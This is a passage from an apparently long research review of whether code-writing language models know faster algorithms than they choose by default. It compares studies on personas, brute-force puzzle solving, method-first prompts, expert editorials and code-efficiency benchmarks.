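The paper then tests a more direct approach, naming the algorithm in the prompt, in 120 trials across three tasks and three models. All 120 programs passed, and 118 used the requested method. In the other two, GPT-5 traversed a tree with an explicit stack instead of using Morris traversal, which avoids a stack by temporarily rewiring the tree's links. The classifier's strict labels put compliance at only 73 of 120, mainly because the classifier had more than one name for the same method.

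This test names the algorithm in the prompt, so it measures whether a model can implement the algorithm but can't show that the model would have recalled it unaided. The persona runs provide that evidence for GPT-5, because the professor prompt doesn't mention matrices. Along with GPT-5's success when the prompt named the method, these runs suggest that it knew the algorithm and could implement it, although its default programs didn't use it.

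Without a cue that elicits the method, the study can't show whether a model lacks it or just doesn't use it by default. A model that never writes Knuth–Morris–Pratt may be unable to write it or may default to the built-in search, and its choices would look the same either way. Pooling the models makes this worse, because a method that appears in 20% of programs may come from only one or two models.

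In a small test, Narula and colleagues recorded the ten most likely candidates for each token as GPT-4o wrote 15 Fibonacci programs, all of which used a loop. With no persona, words such as "matrix" were among the candidates in all five runs, but their probability never exceeded 7.6%. Under the professor persona, their highest probability was between 76% and 99.9%. A model almost always writes a word with a 99.9% probability, so GPT-4o was probably mentioning the matrix method in a comment or explanation while coding a loop. If so, it recalled the method but did not choose it, which would be an example of unused knowledge.

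### Brute force in puzzles

Han, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Creativity or Brute Force?*, studied the same kind of choice in written solutions to brainteasers. They collected the 242 mathematical and 236 logical puzzles that users of a puzzle website had rated hardest. They defined brute force as a simple, exhaustive search through the possibilities, and listed writing code, guessing and checking, and calculations too long for a person to do as typical signs. A creative solution uses an insight to avoid most of that work.

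One puzzle involves two people, Sandy and Sue, who each have at most a million dollars. The clues imply that their amounts are in the ratio 5 to 7, and that moving the first digit of Sue's amount to the end gives Sandy's. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, found the ratio and then searched through the possible amounts, of which there are up to 142,857 pairs. When the prompt discouraged brute force, o3 wrote the digit move as an equation. If d is the first digit of Sue's amount, R is the rest and n is the number of digits, then

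65R = d(5·10ⁿ⁻¹ − 7)

and for amounts up to a million this works only when n = 6 and d = 5. Sue has $538,461 and Sandy has $384,615. The prompt said nothing about how to represent the digits, so o3 found the equation itself.

To measure how often this happened, Han and colleagues gave o3 each model's solution along with the human one and asked whether the model had used brute force. They tried four prompts: a basic request for step-by-step reasoning, a version that called for rigorous reasoning and discouraged brute force, the basic request with a puzzle-specific hint, and a combination of the last two. These are the rates of brute force on the mathematical puzzles:

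| Model | Basic | Brute force discouraged | Hint | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 13.0% | 6.3% | 9.9% | 6.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.0% | 17.6% | 21.2% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.1% | 20.0% | 20.5% | 17.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B | 33.6% | 32.8% | 28.4% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 14B | 37.6% | 34.0% | 38.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 1.5B | 36.4% | 35.6% | 38.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.8% | 38.4% | 38.0% | 35.6% |

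By the same measure, about 13% of the human solutions used brute force, roughly the same as o3's rate with the basic prompt. On the logic puzzles, o3's rate fell from 17.9% with the basic prompt to 12.9% when the prompt discouraged brute force, and to 6.0% when the prompt also included a hint.

An instruction discouraging brute force halved how often o3 used it on the mathematical puzzles and left the model's accuracy at 79.6%. This looks like elicitation, since the instruction discourages one approach without supplying another. The rate of brute force changed by only a few points for most other models, so either they had no better method or the instruction was too weak to bring it out.

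The measurement has some weaknesses. The judge sees only the written solution, so o3 could have searched through the cases in its hidden reasoning and then written up a neat derivation because the prompt asked for one. Han and colleagues checked o3's verdicts by hand on 20 solutions per model and found no errors, but they checked only the verdicts on correctness, not those on whether a solution used brute force. The rates also leave out empty responses, which o3 sometimes returned on the hardest puzzles.

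Han and colleagues also asked whether models use brute force because they are incapable of finding the better solution. They showed each model the human solutions and asked it to summarise them. With the basic prompt, o3 used brute force on 12.9% of the mathematical puzzles whose solutions it summarised adequately and on 10.0% of the others. For DeepSeek-R1, both figures were 20%. With some other prompts, brute force was more common when the summary was inadequate, and Han and colleagues conclude that the same limitation causes both brute force and inadequate summaries. The results for the basic prompt don't support this conclusion for the stronger models. They also don't show that o3 knew the better solutions, because following a solution is easier than finding it.

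### Results from newer models

Most models in these two studies date from 2024 and 2025. Later work tests newer models but mostly measures how efficient their code is, not which algorithms they choose. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality, reports that models' programs are generally slower than fast human reference solutions. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026) found a similar gap in data-science code. On an efficiency score that covers only correct programs, the best model, Kimi-K2.5, reached 73.6%, compared with 86.6% for the human reference. On the 131 tasks that six models all solved, GPT-5.4 scored 73.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 70.9%. Song and colleagues also found that recent models sometimes write programs that pass the tests but miss the required time complexity.

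*Improving the Energy-Efficiency of the Code Generated by LLMs through Effective Prompting* (2026) tested whether models can write more energy-efficient code than they do by default. Rekhi, Zhang and colleagues gave ten models 878 LeetCode problems, first with a plain prompt and then with eight prompts that asked for efficient code, and measured the energy that correct programs used. The Python comparison covers the 537 problems that every model solved under every prompt.

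The best prompt cut energy use by 5% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 11% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the two newest proprietary models in the test, but by 39% for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 50% for Granite-4.0-H-Small, a smaller open-weight model. Rekhi and colleagues conclude that several models can write more efficient code but don't consistently do so unless asked. GPT-5.6 Terra showed little room for improvement, at least on these problems, which all date from before 2024. Their standard solutions were probably in the training data.

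Asking for efficiency also sometimes increased energy use. When the prompt asked GPT-OSS-120B to optimise its own default program, the new Python code used 74% more energy on average. The prompt that cut the energy use of Claude 4.5 Haiku's Python code by 39% increased that of its C++ code by 21%. A better algorithm should usually help in both languages, so much of the Python saving may have come from details such as built-in functions. However, the sets of problems differed between the languages, and energy use alone doesn't show which algorithm a program uses.

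Jangra and Muresan come closer to measuring choice. They had 24 models write 50 solutions to each of 1,000 contest problems, with no instruction about method, and compared these with pools of typically about 25 human solutions. Their diversity score estimates the number of distinct algorithms in a set, ranging from 1 if all the solutions are the same to the number of solutions if they are all completely different. Human solutions averaged 14.27, while the most diverse model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, averaged 4.84. The similarity measure behind the score agrees only moderately well with stronger models' judgments, so the comparison is more reliable than either number.

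The models also tended to use the approach more popular among human programmers. Pooling solutions from all 24 models gave less variety than prompting a single model well. With three open-weight models, Jangra and Muresan tried several ways to increase variety, including higher temperatures and repeated requests for a solution unlike the earlier ones. The best result was about 70% of human diversity, so even 50 default samples can miss many methods a model is able to write.

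## Experiments that ask for a faster method before the code

An experimenter who wants faster code can phrase the request in three ways. The first adds "make it efficient" to the task prompt, and the model still writes its program in one go. The second asks the model to "improve this code" after a first program has been written. The third asks it to "name a better strategy, then write it." This is a method-first prompt, since the model has to describe a method before it writes the final program.

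Few of the experiments that asked for a faster method checked which algorithm the programs used. Most measured correctness or running time, so they give indirect evidence of which algorithm the model chose.

### Writing about the algorithm first

An early method-first prompt comes from *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners* (Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The paper introduced *analogical prompting*, in which a model recalls and solves similar problems before solving the one it was given. The version for programming has the model identify the algorithms the problem needs, write a tutorial on them, make up three example problems with solutions, and only then write the program. All the added material comes from the model.

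One of their problems gives a sequence of n numbers, each 1 or 2, and asks for the smallest k such that the product of the first k numbers equals the product of the rest. Recomputing both products for every k takes about n² multiplications. GPT-3.5 named a "prefix product algorithm", which keeps running products and updates them with one multiplication and one division per step, and then implemented it correctly. When the prompt only told it to think step by step, GPT-3.5 didn't use running products and its program was wrong. (Counting the 2s would be simpler still, because the products match exactly when both parts contain the same number of 2s.)

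Yasunaga and colleagues tested the prompts on level-A problems from 2023 on Codeforces, a contest website. These are usually the easiest problems in a contest. The table shows the share that each model solved on the first attempt.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 8% | 16% |
| Think step by step | 9% | 16% |
| Write example problems first | 13% | 17% |
| Write a tutorial, then example problems | 15% | 19% |

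Writing about the algorithm helped both models a little and brought GPT-3.5 almost level with GPT-4's default score. The tutorial accounts for only two points of each gain. The experiment measured correctness, not speed, so it can't show whether the models switched from slow algorithms to fast ones.

It also lacks a placebo. *Relevant or Random* (2024) used one for reasoning tasks, having models write random examples instead of relevant ones. The random examples worked about as well and sometimes better. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, random examples about biology improved performance by 4%. The accuracy of the examples mattered most. If the same holds for programming, some of the benefit of a method-first prompt comes from writing correct text of any kind before the answer.

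A check by Yasunaga and colleagues also suggests that recalling the right kind of method is often not enough. They read the examples that the model had written for 50 maths problems it solved and 50 it failed. The examples were relevant and correct for 35 of the solved problems and 28 of the failed ones, a difference small enough to be chance. In 12 of those 28 failures the examples didn't carry over to the new problem, and in 8 the model followed one of them too closely.

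### Three requests compared

Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried all three requests on the same models in *On Evaluating the Efficiency of Source Code Generated by LLMs*. For the first, they added "Please make the code as time efficient as possible" to the task. For the second, they let the model write a program and then told it to optimise the code. For the third, they also started from a finished program, but asked the model for a potential strategy to make it more efficient before asking for the new version.

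They measured speed-up as the old running time divided by the new one. These are the averages for GPT-4, in the version from November 2023:

| Request | HumanEval | MBPP | LeetCode, easy | LeetCode, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make it efficient | 1.06 | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.07 |
| Improve this code | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.15 | 1.16 |
| Name a strategy, then write it | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

MBPP, like HumanEval, is a set of short Python tasks, and the test inputs in both are too small to show most differences in time complexity. The LeetCode tests use larger inputs. On the medium problems, a second attempt at the code helped more than asking for speed at the start, but also naming a strategy added only 0.02. DeepSeek Coder 33B, an open-weight model, did not exceed 1.05 under any request.

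An average of 1.18 could still come from a large change in a few programs. GPT-4 and DeepSeek Coder had both solved only 12 of the medium problems. If the average covers those 12, it would reach 1.18 if one program became 3.2 times as fast and the others stayed the same.

Niu and colleagues also assigned a speed-up of 1 to any rewrite that failed its tests or ran more slowly, so the average could not fall below 1 and does not show how often rewriting made the code worse. If half the rewrites failed their tests and the other half ran 1.36 times as fast, the average would again be 1.18. For the same reason, random variation in timing could only raise the averages.

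The wording of the third request may also have limited its effect. The request was for a strategy to improve the existing code, and a model can answer that by suggesting a faster container or fewer copies. "Is there a faster method for this task?" is a more direct way to ask for a different algorithm.

### One sentence about time complexity

Zhang and Kothari (2025), in *Holistic Evaluation of State-of-the-Art LLMs for Code Generation*, chose 202 medium and hard LeetCode problems on which a poor algorithm often exceeds the time limit. Each of six models wrote one program per problem in each of five languages, both with and without the sentence "Optimize the time complexity of your algorithm." This instruction is a version of "make it efficient" that directs the model to the algorithm rather than to small savings in the code.

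Adding up the five languages gives 1,010 programs per model and prompt. The table shows how many ran out of time.

| Model | Without the sentence | With the sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52 | 28 | −46% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 135 | 92 | −32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 69 | −25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89 | 67 | −25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 397 | 373 | −6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 139 | 141 | +1% |

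Adding one sentence to the prompt, without naming a method, cut time-limit failures by between a quarter and almost half for four of the six models. These models apparently knew faster algorithms but had not selected them, even though the plain prompt already stated the input sizes. The largest proportional drop came from DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model in the group, which could use the sentence to guide a long search before writing any code.

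Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results barely changed, and in Go its failures rose from 26 to 29. Zhang and Kothari suggest that it may already have been close to its best. But DeepSeek-R1 ran out of time less than half as often on the same problems, so much better results were possible. Claude may have lacked the faster methods or needed a stronger request to use them. Llama's 373 remaining failures could have either explanation.

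Zhang and Kothari report only time-limit failures for this comparison. A program that stopped running out of time but started giving wrong answers would therefore count as an improvement. Readers would need the pass rates under both prompts to know how many of the 24 programs DeepSeek-R1 gained were correct.

### Exploring several algorithms before coding

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM4EFFI*, built a longer procedure around the method-first idea:

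1. The model restates the task, including its inputs, outputs and edge cases.
2. It designs five algorithms with the lowest time complexity it can manage and writes them in pseudocode.
3. It lists ways to implement each algorithm efficiently, and then writes five programs.
4. It makes up 20 test cases, discards those that look wrong, repairs the programs that fail, and submits the one that passes the most tests.

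The prompts contain no information about the right algorithm for the task, so any method in the final program came from the model.

Ye and colleagues compared this procedure with a direct request for efficient and correct code, and with ECCO, an earlier procedure in which the model writes a program, criticises it and revises it. The table gives results on ENAMEL, the efficiency benchmark by Qiu and colleagues, where an eff@1 of 1 means the model's code is as efficient as an expert's.

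| Model | Measure | Make it efficient | Improve this code | Algorithms first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | eff@1 | 0.511 | 0.458 | 0.604 |
| | pass@1 | 86.6% | 75.4% | 89.4% |
| GPT-4o | eff@1 | 0.476 | 0.386 | 0.553 |
| | pass@1 | 81.0% | 64.8% | 83.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | eff@1 | 0.483 | 0.308 | 0.499 |
| | pass@1 | 80.3% | 57.8% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | eff@1 | 0.504 | 0.419 | 0.513 |
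| | pass@1 | 85.2% | 71.8% | 86.6% |

Exploring algorithms first clearly helped the two strongest models but made very little difference for the other two. Prompting with "Improve this code" worsened every model's results on both measures. If GPT-4o's first programs under ECCO were about as good as those it wrote directly, the revision must have broken at least a fifth of the correct programs.

The wording of the ECCO prompt probably contributed. The model had to explain why the code was "incorrect or inefficient", which presupposes a fault, so it needed to find something to change even in a program that was already correct and fast. But on Mercury, a benchmark of LeetCode problems, the same procedure raised GPT-4o's pass@1 from 87.5% to 92.2%.

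Besides asking for a method first, the full LLM4EFFI procedure writes five programs, tests them and repairs them, while the direct request gets one attempt. To isolate the method-first step, Ye and colleagues ran a version without it, but the prompt for that version also dropped all mention of efficiency in the first programs. A better comparison is a variant in which the model wrote five programs to be as efficient as possible, suggested strategies for improving them, and then went through the same testing and repair. Compared with the full procedure, eff@1 in this variant fell from 0.604 to 0.547 for DeepSeek-V3, but only from 0.513 to 0.510 for Qwen2.5-Coder. Thinking about algorithms before writing any code therefore helped DeepSeek-V3 but made almost no difference for Qwen2.5-Coder.

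In another variant, the model wrote and repaired a program before exploring algorithms. DeepSeek-V3's eff@1 fell to 0.539, and its pass@1 on Mercury dropped from 96.1% to 74.6%. Ye and colleagues conclude that early attention to correctness limits the search for fast algorithms. A simpler explanation for much of the drop is that this variant ended with a rewrite, and they describe no repair step after it.

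One task from the paper shows a change of algorithm. The program must return the nth number that is both prime and a Fibonacci number. The usual program generates Fibonacci numbers and tests each for primality by dividing it by every integer up to its square root. For the twelfth such number, 99,194,853,094,755,497, that takes about 315 million divisions. LLM4EFFI's program used the Miller–Rabin test, which needs about 57 squarings per round for a number of this size. A round can wrongly accept a number that isn't prime, so the program runs several. LLM4EFFI's program scored 1.28, above the expert's reference solution, while the programs from the two procedures that revised existing code scored about 0.34.

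In a second example, all the procedures produced algorithms with similar time complexity. LLM4EFFI's program was faster mainly because of details such as replacing a list with a more compact array. Some of the average gain therefore comes from better implementation of the same algorithm.

### Asking for the method or supplying it

AlgoBench comes closer to measuring algorithm selection because its verifier checks the algorithm as well as the output. Song and colleagues compared six prompts on the benchmark's altered contest problems. The direct prompt already includes a request for an efficient solution.

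The paper's reasoning prompt is a method-first prompt that tells the model to find the constraint that determines the required speed, work out the time complexity it needs, choose an algorithm and check the edge cases before writing the program. According to the paper, another prompt, called skill-guided, has the model first identify the change of method. But the template in the appendix gives the model a hint instead, listing the required complexity, the expected type of algorithm and the algorithms to avoid.

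These are the results for GPT-4o-mini:

| Prompt | pass@1 | pass@5 | OptT | TrapRate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 44.3% | 81.8% | 63.6% | 18.2% |
| Reasoning (method first) | 81.8% | 81.8% | 63.6% | 18.2% |
| Revision with feedback | 52.4% | 71.3% | 48.1% | 22.6% |
| Skill-guided (hint) | 67.2% | 84.3% | 72.5% | 11.8% |

OptT is the share of programs that are correct and fast enough, and TrapRate is the share of incorrect programs that reuse the old algorithm. The skill-guided prompt raised OptT from 63.6% to 72.5% and cut TrapRate from 18.2% to 11.8%. If the appendix shows the prompt that Song and colleagues used, these changes measure the effect of telling the model which algorithm to use, and they aren't evidence that asking the model to identify the method works.

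The reasoning prompt left both measures unchanged but almost doubled pass@1, raising it to the direct prompt's pass@5. This suggests that GPT-4o-mini could already solve most of the problems within five attempts, and that reasoning about the method made its first attempt more reliable. If OptT is based only on the best of five programs, it could stay unchanged even if the model picked the right algorithm more often.

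Revision did worse than the direct prompt on OptT, although the feedback could be very specific, such as the paper's example of replacing a linear scan with a segment tree. Even with a hint, revising an existing program was not obviously better than writing a new one.

All of these comparisons are fragile. Song and colleagues state that they fully verified the five older models on only 11 problems. An OptT of 63.6% matches 7 of those problems and 72.7% matches 8, so the gain from the skill-guided prompt may come from a single problem. For five of the seven models, OptT under the direct prompt exceeds pass@1, which the definition of OptT should not allow.

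Some scores also differ between tables. GPT-4o's pass@1 under the direct prompt is 50.0% in two tables and 72.7% in two others. Its score with the reasoning prompt is 54.5%, so reasoning first helped slightly or hurt substantially, depending on which direct-prompt score is used. The paper draws both conclusions in different places.

The results for the two newest models come from 52 problems each and are somewhat more reliable. The reasoning prompt, which has the model work out the method first, raised pass@1 from 55.8% to 69.9% for GPT-5.4 and from 56.5% to 74.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. When the models failed, though, they reused the old algorithm nearly as often as before. TrapRate barely changed for GPT-5.4 (19.2% to 18.1%) and fell from 12.8% to 9.2% for Claude.

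### When the model already plans

A later experiment found no reliable benefit from planning. Alarifi and Alam (2026), in *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming*, gave GPT-5.5 five contest-style tasks in nine prompt styles, with nine runs per style. One style included an instruction to choose the algorithm, data structures and target complexity before coding. The model did this planning internally because its answer could contain only code.

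On three tasks from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students, the plan-first prompt averaged 42.3 points out of 100. The shortest prompt averaged 39.0, and a prompt that presented the task as a competition against other solvers averaged 47.5. The plan-first and shortest prompts had the same median score, 38.8, which a few unusual runs would barely affect.

The other two tasks measured speed. In one, the program had to find the largest group of points in a network that are all connected to each other. The plan-first prompt tied for the best median, but the runs within each prompt style varied so much that the differences between styles could easily be due to chance (p = 0.97).

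The remaining task was to split N numbers into two groups with sums as close as possible. Each program ran on larger and larger inputs until it needed more than a second. Programs from the plan-first prompt never got past N = 43, while those from the shortest prompt reached 45 in five of nine runs. With Alarifi and Alam's baseline algorithm, each extra number multiplies the work by about 1.4, so going from 43 to 45 roughly doubles it. They treat the difference as tentative, since they graded the programs in a fixed order on a fanless laptop and reached the plan-first programs near the end, when heat may have slowed the machine.

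The absolute scores are more informative than the ranking because they show that the typical program didn't use brute force, even with the shortest prompt. The median run for every style reached at least N = 42. Trying every split of 42 numbers means checking 2⁴¹ splits, about 2.2 trillion, which is impossible in a second. The baseline algorithm, *meet in the middle*, lists the possible sums for each half of the numbers and then looks for the best match between the two lists. For N = 42, each list has only 2²¹ entries, about 2.1 million.

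All nine prompts stated the time limit and explained that larger inputs earned more credit, so none was strictly a default prompt. GPT-5.5 also reasons before it answers. An instruction to plan probably adds little when a model already has a clear reason to look for a fast algorithm and time to think. This fits the small energy savings that Rekhi and colleagues got when they asked GPT-5.6 Terra for efficient code.

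### A worked example with digit sums

Speed-ups can also mislead about what a model has found. In January 2025, a data scientist published an informal test in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to write a program that takes a list of one million random integers between 1 and 100,000 and finds the difference between the smallest and largest numbers whose digits add up to 30. The obvious program goes through the list, adds up the digits of each number and keeps track of the smallest and largest that qualify. Claude's first version did this in 657 milliseconds.

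The tester then ran two conversations. In one, he replied "write better code" four times. In the other, he told Claude at the start to write fully optimised code and to plan all the optimisations first. He then kept replying that the code was still not fully optimised. The table gives the speed of each program relative to the 657-millisecond version.

| Program | "Write better code" | Plan first, then demand more |
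|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 59 |
| Second | 2.7 | 9.1, wrong digit sums |
| Third | 5.1, after repairs by hand | 65, wrong digit sums, after repairs by hand |
| Fourth | 4.1 | 100, wrong digit sums, after repairs by hand |
| Fifth | 100 | 95, correct, after repairs by hand |

Planning before coding produced a program 59 times as fast in one step, while the vague request took four rounds to produce a large gain. The instructions in the planning conversation also mentioned parallel processing and operations on whole arrays, so the speedup can't be attributed to planning alone. Each conversation was run only once.

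The wrong digit sums came from an attempt to speed up the arithmetic. The program split each number into groups of four bits instead of dividing by 10, so it added up the base-16 digits. The number 3,999 is F9F in base 16, where F stands for 15, so the program calculated 15 + 9 + 15 = 39 instead of 30. It also accepted 255, which is FF, as a number with digit sum 30. The code looked more sophisticated than before and ran without errors, but on a list that contains every number from 1 to 100,000, it gives 99,735 instead of the correct 95,931.

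Most of the 100-fold speedup came from compiling the Python code. Claude also improved the method by calculating each value's digit sum once and storing it in a table, which avoids repeated work because a million entries can take only 100,000 different values. But all the programs still went through the whole list, so their running time grew in proportion to its length.

Readers who discussed the test online found better ideas. One reader suggested calculating a digit sum only for numbers below the current minimum or above the current maximum. Once the program has found 3,999 and 99,930, only about 4% of the range falls outside them, so it can skip nearly all the digit sums. The reader measured a speed-up of roughly five to eight times from that change alone.

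Another reader noticed that 3,999 and 99,930 are the extreme values with digit sum 30. Three digits can add up to at most 27, so the smallest such number needs four digits, and its first digit must be at least 3. The largest takes as many nines as possible from the left, which leaves a 3 and a 0. The chance that a particular value is missing from the list is

(1 − 1/100,000)^1,000,000 ≈ e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.000045

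so the chance that at least one of the two is missing is about 1 in 11,000. A program can look for these two values first and return 99,930 − 3,999 = 95,931 if it finds both. Otherwise, it falls back on the ordinary search, which keeps it correct for every list.

With this shortcut, the average running time no longer depends on the length of the list. A given value first appears after about 100,000 entries on average, so the two searches together check about 200,000. In the reader's timings, the running time fell from 1.6 seconds to 0.0004 seconds, a factor of 4,000.

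Claude didn't propose the shortcut in either conversation. A reader in the online discussion asked OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, to look for tricks that would make the common case fast. o1 wrote the obvious loop. The reader then asked what result the function was most likely to return, and o1 worked out the answer, estimated the probability of an exception and rewrote the program to use the shortcut. It clearly had the mathematics it needed, but the question pointed to the key observation that the answer is almost always the same. By the definitions used here, the question was a hint, although the reader never mentioned an algorithm.

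### When asking helps and when it hurts

A simple calculation accounts for much of the disagreement between these experiments. Suppose a model's default program is already correct and fast on a share c of tasks. On the other tasks, asking for a better method produces a correct and fast program with probability g. On the tasks where the default was already good, asking spoils the result with probability b. The share of good programs then changes by

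(1 − c)·g − c·b

If g = 0.3 and b = 0.1, asking for a faster method raises the share by 14 percentage points when c = 0.4 but lowers it by 6 points when c = 0.9. Asking can therefore help on hard problems, where c is low, and hurt on easy ones.

The question is most useful when the model often defaults to a slow method but knows a better one, as with DeepSeek-R1 on the problems that Zhang and Kothari selected. It does little when g is close to zero, because the model doesn't know a faster method or can't implement it, or when c is close to one. A high c may be why planning made no clear difference to GPT-5.5 on the number-splitting task.

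Errors are more likely when the prompt implies that a good program is faulty, or when the user keeps demanding more speed after the easy gains are gone. Testing reduces b, because a user can keep the old program if the new one fails the tests. When Ye and colleagues removed testing and repair from LLM4EFFI, DeepSeek-V3's pass@1 on ENAMEL fell from 89.4% to 81.7%.

A slow but correct program helps with this testing because its answers on small inputs show whether a faster program is right. Song and colleagues check their reference solutions this way, comparing them with brute-force programs on at least 1,000 small random inputs. A test on one short list containing 255 would have exposed the error in Claude's digit sums.

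## Experiments that supply the algorithm

A model that keeps writing slow code after someone asks for faster code may not know a faster method, or it may know one but be unable to implement it. An experimenter can separate these explanations by putting the right algorithm in the prompt. If the code improves, the model had failed to recall or select the algorithm, because the hint replaces both steps. If the program is still slow or wrong, the fault is likely in implementation.

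The comparison also gives a rough estimate of how often a model finds the algorithm unaided. Suppose the hint never hurts, so the model also solves with the hint every problem it solves by default. Then, among the problems it can implement,

share found unaided = default solve rate / solve rate with the hint

Experimenters need a third condition to separate recall from selection: a method-first prompt, which asks the model to describe a method before solving the problem. If the model's own description helps as much as an expert's, the model probably had the knowledge. If only the expert's description helps, the expert supplied something the model didn't produce.

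### Contest problems with and without an editorial

Hadhoud and colleagues ran all three conditions on 83 contest problems from 2017 to 2025. The problems come from regional rounds of the ICPC, a programming contest for university teams, and from exams in a course at the National University of Singapore. The major public contest sites don't host them, so their solutions are less likely to be in the models' training data.

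Each of 19 models from 2024 and 2025 wrote three C++ programs per problem, one from the problem alone, one from the problem plus an editorial the model had just written, and one from the problem plus an editorial by the person who set or tested the problem. A program counted as a solution only if it passed the contest's full test suite within the time and memory limits. The table shows the average for all 19 models and the results for eight of them.

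| Model | No editorial | Own editorial | Expert's editorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 68.7% | 83.1% |
| o3 | 51.8% | 45.8% | 63.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4% | 45.8% | 72.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41.0% | 31.3% | 59.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.9% | 45.8% | 43.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 21.7% | 30.1% | 47.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 19.3% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.8% | 6.0% | 8.4% |
| Average of all 19 | 23.2% | 23.1% | 37.7% |

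The expert's editorial helped every model, by 3.6 to 31.3 percentage points. A model's own editorial made almost no difference on average, but eight models improved, ten got worse and one stayed the same.

By the formula above, GPT-5 found a workable algorithm unaided on about 81% of the problems it could implement (56 of 69), and Claude Sonnet 4 did so on 35% (14 of 40). Most models evidently lacked the algorithm, and asking them to plan didn't produce it. Calling this a failure of "recall" is slightly misleading, because many contest problems depend on an observation specific to that problem, which a model has to work out. The 14.5-point average gain therefore mostly reflects what the expert taught the models rather than knowledge they already held.

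DeepSeek-R1 is the exception, solving 24 problems directly and 38 with its own editorial, and improving on easy, medium and hard problems. It received no information about the algorithm, so this improvement is the study's best evidence of knowledge that the plain prompt did not elicit. However, writing an editorial also gives the model a second round of reasoning, and Hadhoud and colleagues had no placebo condition to control for this, such as asking the model to restate the problem at length.

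DeepSeek-R1 also solved two more problems with its own editorials than with the expert's. It solved 23 of the 26 easiest problems with its own and 17 with the expert's, but the expert's worked better on problems of medium difficulty. Expert editorials are often terse because their writers assume readers know the standard contest techniques. On one problem, the expert who graded the editorials found DeepSeek-R1's explanation easier to follow than the official one, although both described the same idea.

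In the expert condition, the average model failed 62.3% of the problems, and 83.5% of the hardest third, even with a correct editorial in the prompt. Hadhoud and colleagues attribute these failures to implementation, but some may have occurred because the models couldn't understand the editorial.

### How a flawed plan locks a model in

A reasoning model that codes directly can try an approach, notice that it fails on an example, and switch before answering. When Hadhoud and colleagues had models code from their own editorials, they kept each editorial fixed, so a mistake in it carried over into the code. They suggest that this keeps some models on a bad plan they might otherwise have dropped.

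Some of the mistakes were small. One problem requires the longest path ending at each point of a network and the longest path starting there. GPT-5's editorial passed values forward through the network but never backward, so it computed only half of what the solution needs. In another problem, DeepSeek-R1 added a condition that isn't in the problem statement, which ruled out valid answers.

To check this on a larger scale, Hadhoud and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro grade every model's editorials against the expert ones. In 18 of 22 cases, its grade matched the human expert's on whether an editorial was correct. When Gemini graded an editorial's algorithm as wrong, the resulting program nearly always gave wrong answers, so the models rarely corrected a bad plan while coding.

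That doesn't prove the plan caused the failure, since a model that writes a wrong editorial might have failed the problem anyway. The drop in o3's score is weak evidence for lock-in. With its own editorials, o3 solved two more of the easy problems but seven fewer of the others, so its results changed on at least nine problems. If each change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least as lopsided as seven to two would happen about 18% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B's drop from 34 problems to 26 is harder to attribute to chance, provided few gains offset the losses.

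Hadhoud and colleagues provide better support with an experiment that paired different models. They had three open-weight models write code from editorials by stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Every pairing did at least as well as the same coder working from its own editorial, and many did much better. Each comparison used the same coder, so the quality of the plan must account for most of the difference. Sometimes the coder scored higher than it did with the expert's editorial, so a clear plan from another model can evidently be a better hint than a terse one from an expert.

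### Why the solve rate is a poor measure of speed

A contest judge rejects programs that are too slow as well as programs that give wrong answers, so an editorial can raise the solve rate by fixing either fault. Most rejected programs in this study gave wrong answers, so the gains probably come more from correctness than from speed. Of the seven editorials the human expert marked as faulty, five described a wrong algorithm and two described a correct one that was too slow.

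The Claude models came closer to the pattern of unused knowledge. They exceeded the time limit unusually often, and Gemini more often judged their editorials correct but suboptimal. Claude Sonnet 4 also gained the most from the expert's editorials. It may have had workable ideas but lacked the optimisation needed to make them fast enough, though the solve rates alone can't confirm this.

Older results show that a correct program can be far from efficient. Qiu and colleagues picked 20 hard problems from their 2024 benchmark for which the best algorithm has a much lower time complexity than the obvious one. One problem is to count how often the digit 7 appears in the integers below n that are divisible by 11 or 13. The obvious program checks every integer and takes O(n log n) time, while the expert's solution works digit by digit and takes O(log n). Another is to determine whether rotating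 a list can sort it. Trying every rotation takes O(n²) time, but one pass is enough because a rotated sorted list, read as a circle, decreases at most once.

The table compares correctness with eff@k, the expected efficiency score of the best of k programs, where 1 means as fast as the expert's.

| Model | pass@1 | eff@1 | pass@100 | eff@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 48.8% | 0.120 | 95.0% | 0.483 |
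| Claude 3 Sonnet | 57.7% | 0.184 | 95.0% | 0.450 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 69.2% | 0.149 | 77.5% | 0.266 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66.0% | 0.246 | 75.0% | 0.359 |

Claude 3 Haiku had the highest pass@1 of the four models and the second-lowest eff@1. Its correct programs had an average efficiency score of about 0.22. A program that matches the expert on the smallest of the three input sizes and times out on the other two would score 0.3. With 100 attempts, ChatGPT solved nearly every problem at least once, but its best programs averaged less than half the expert's score.

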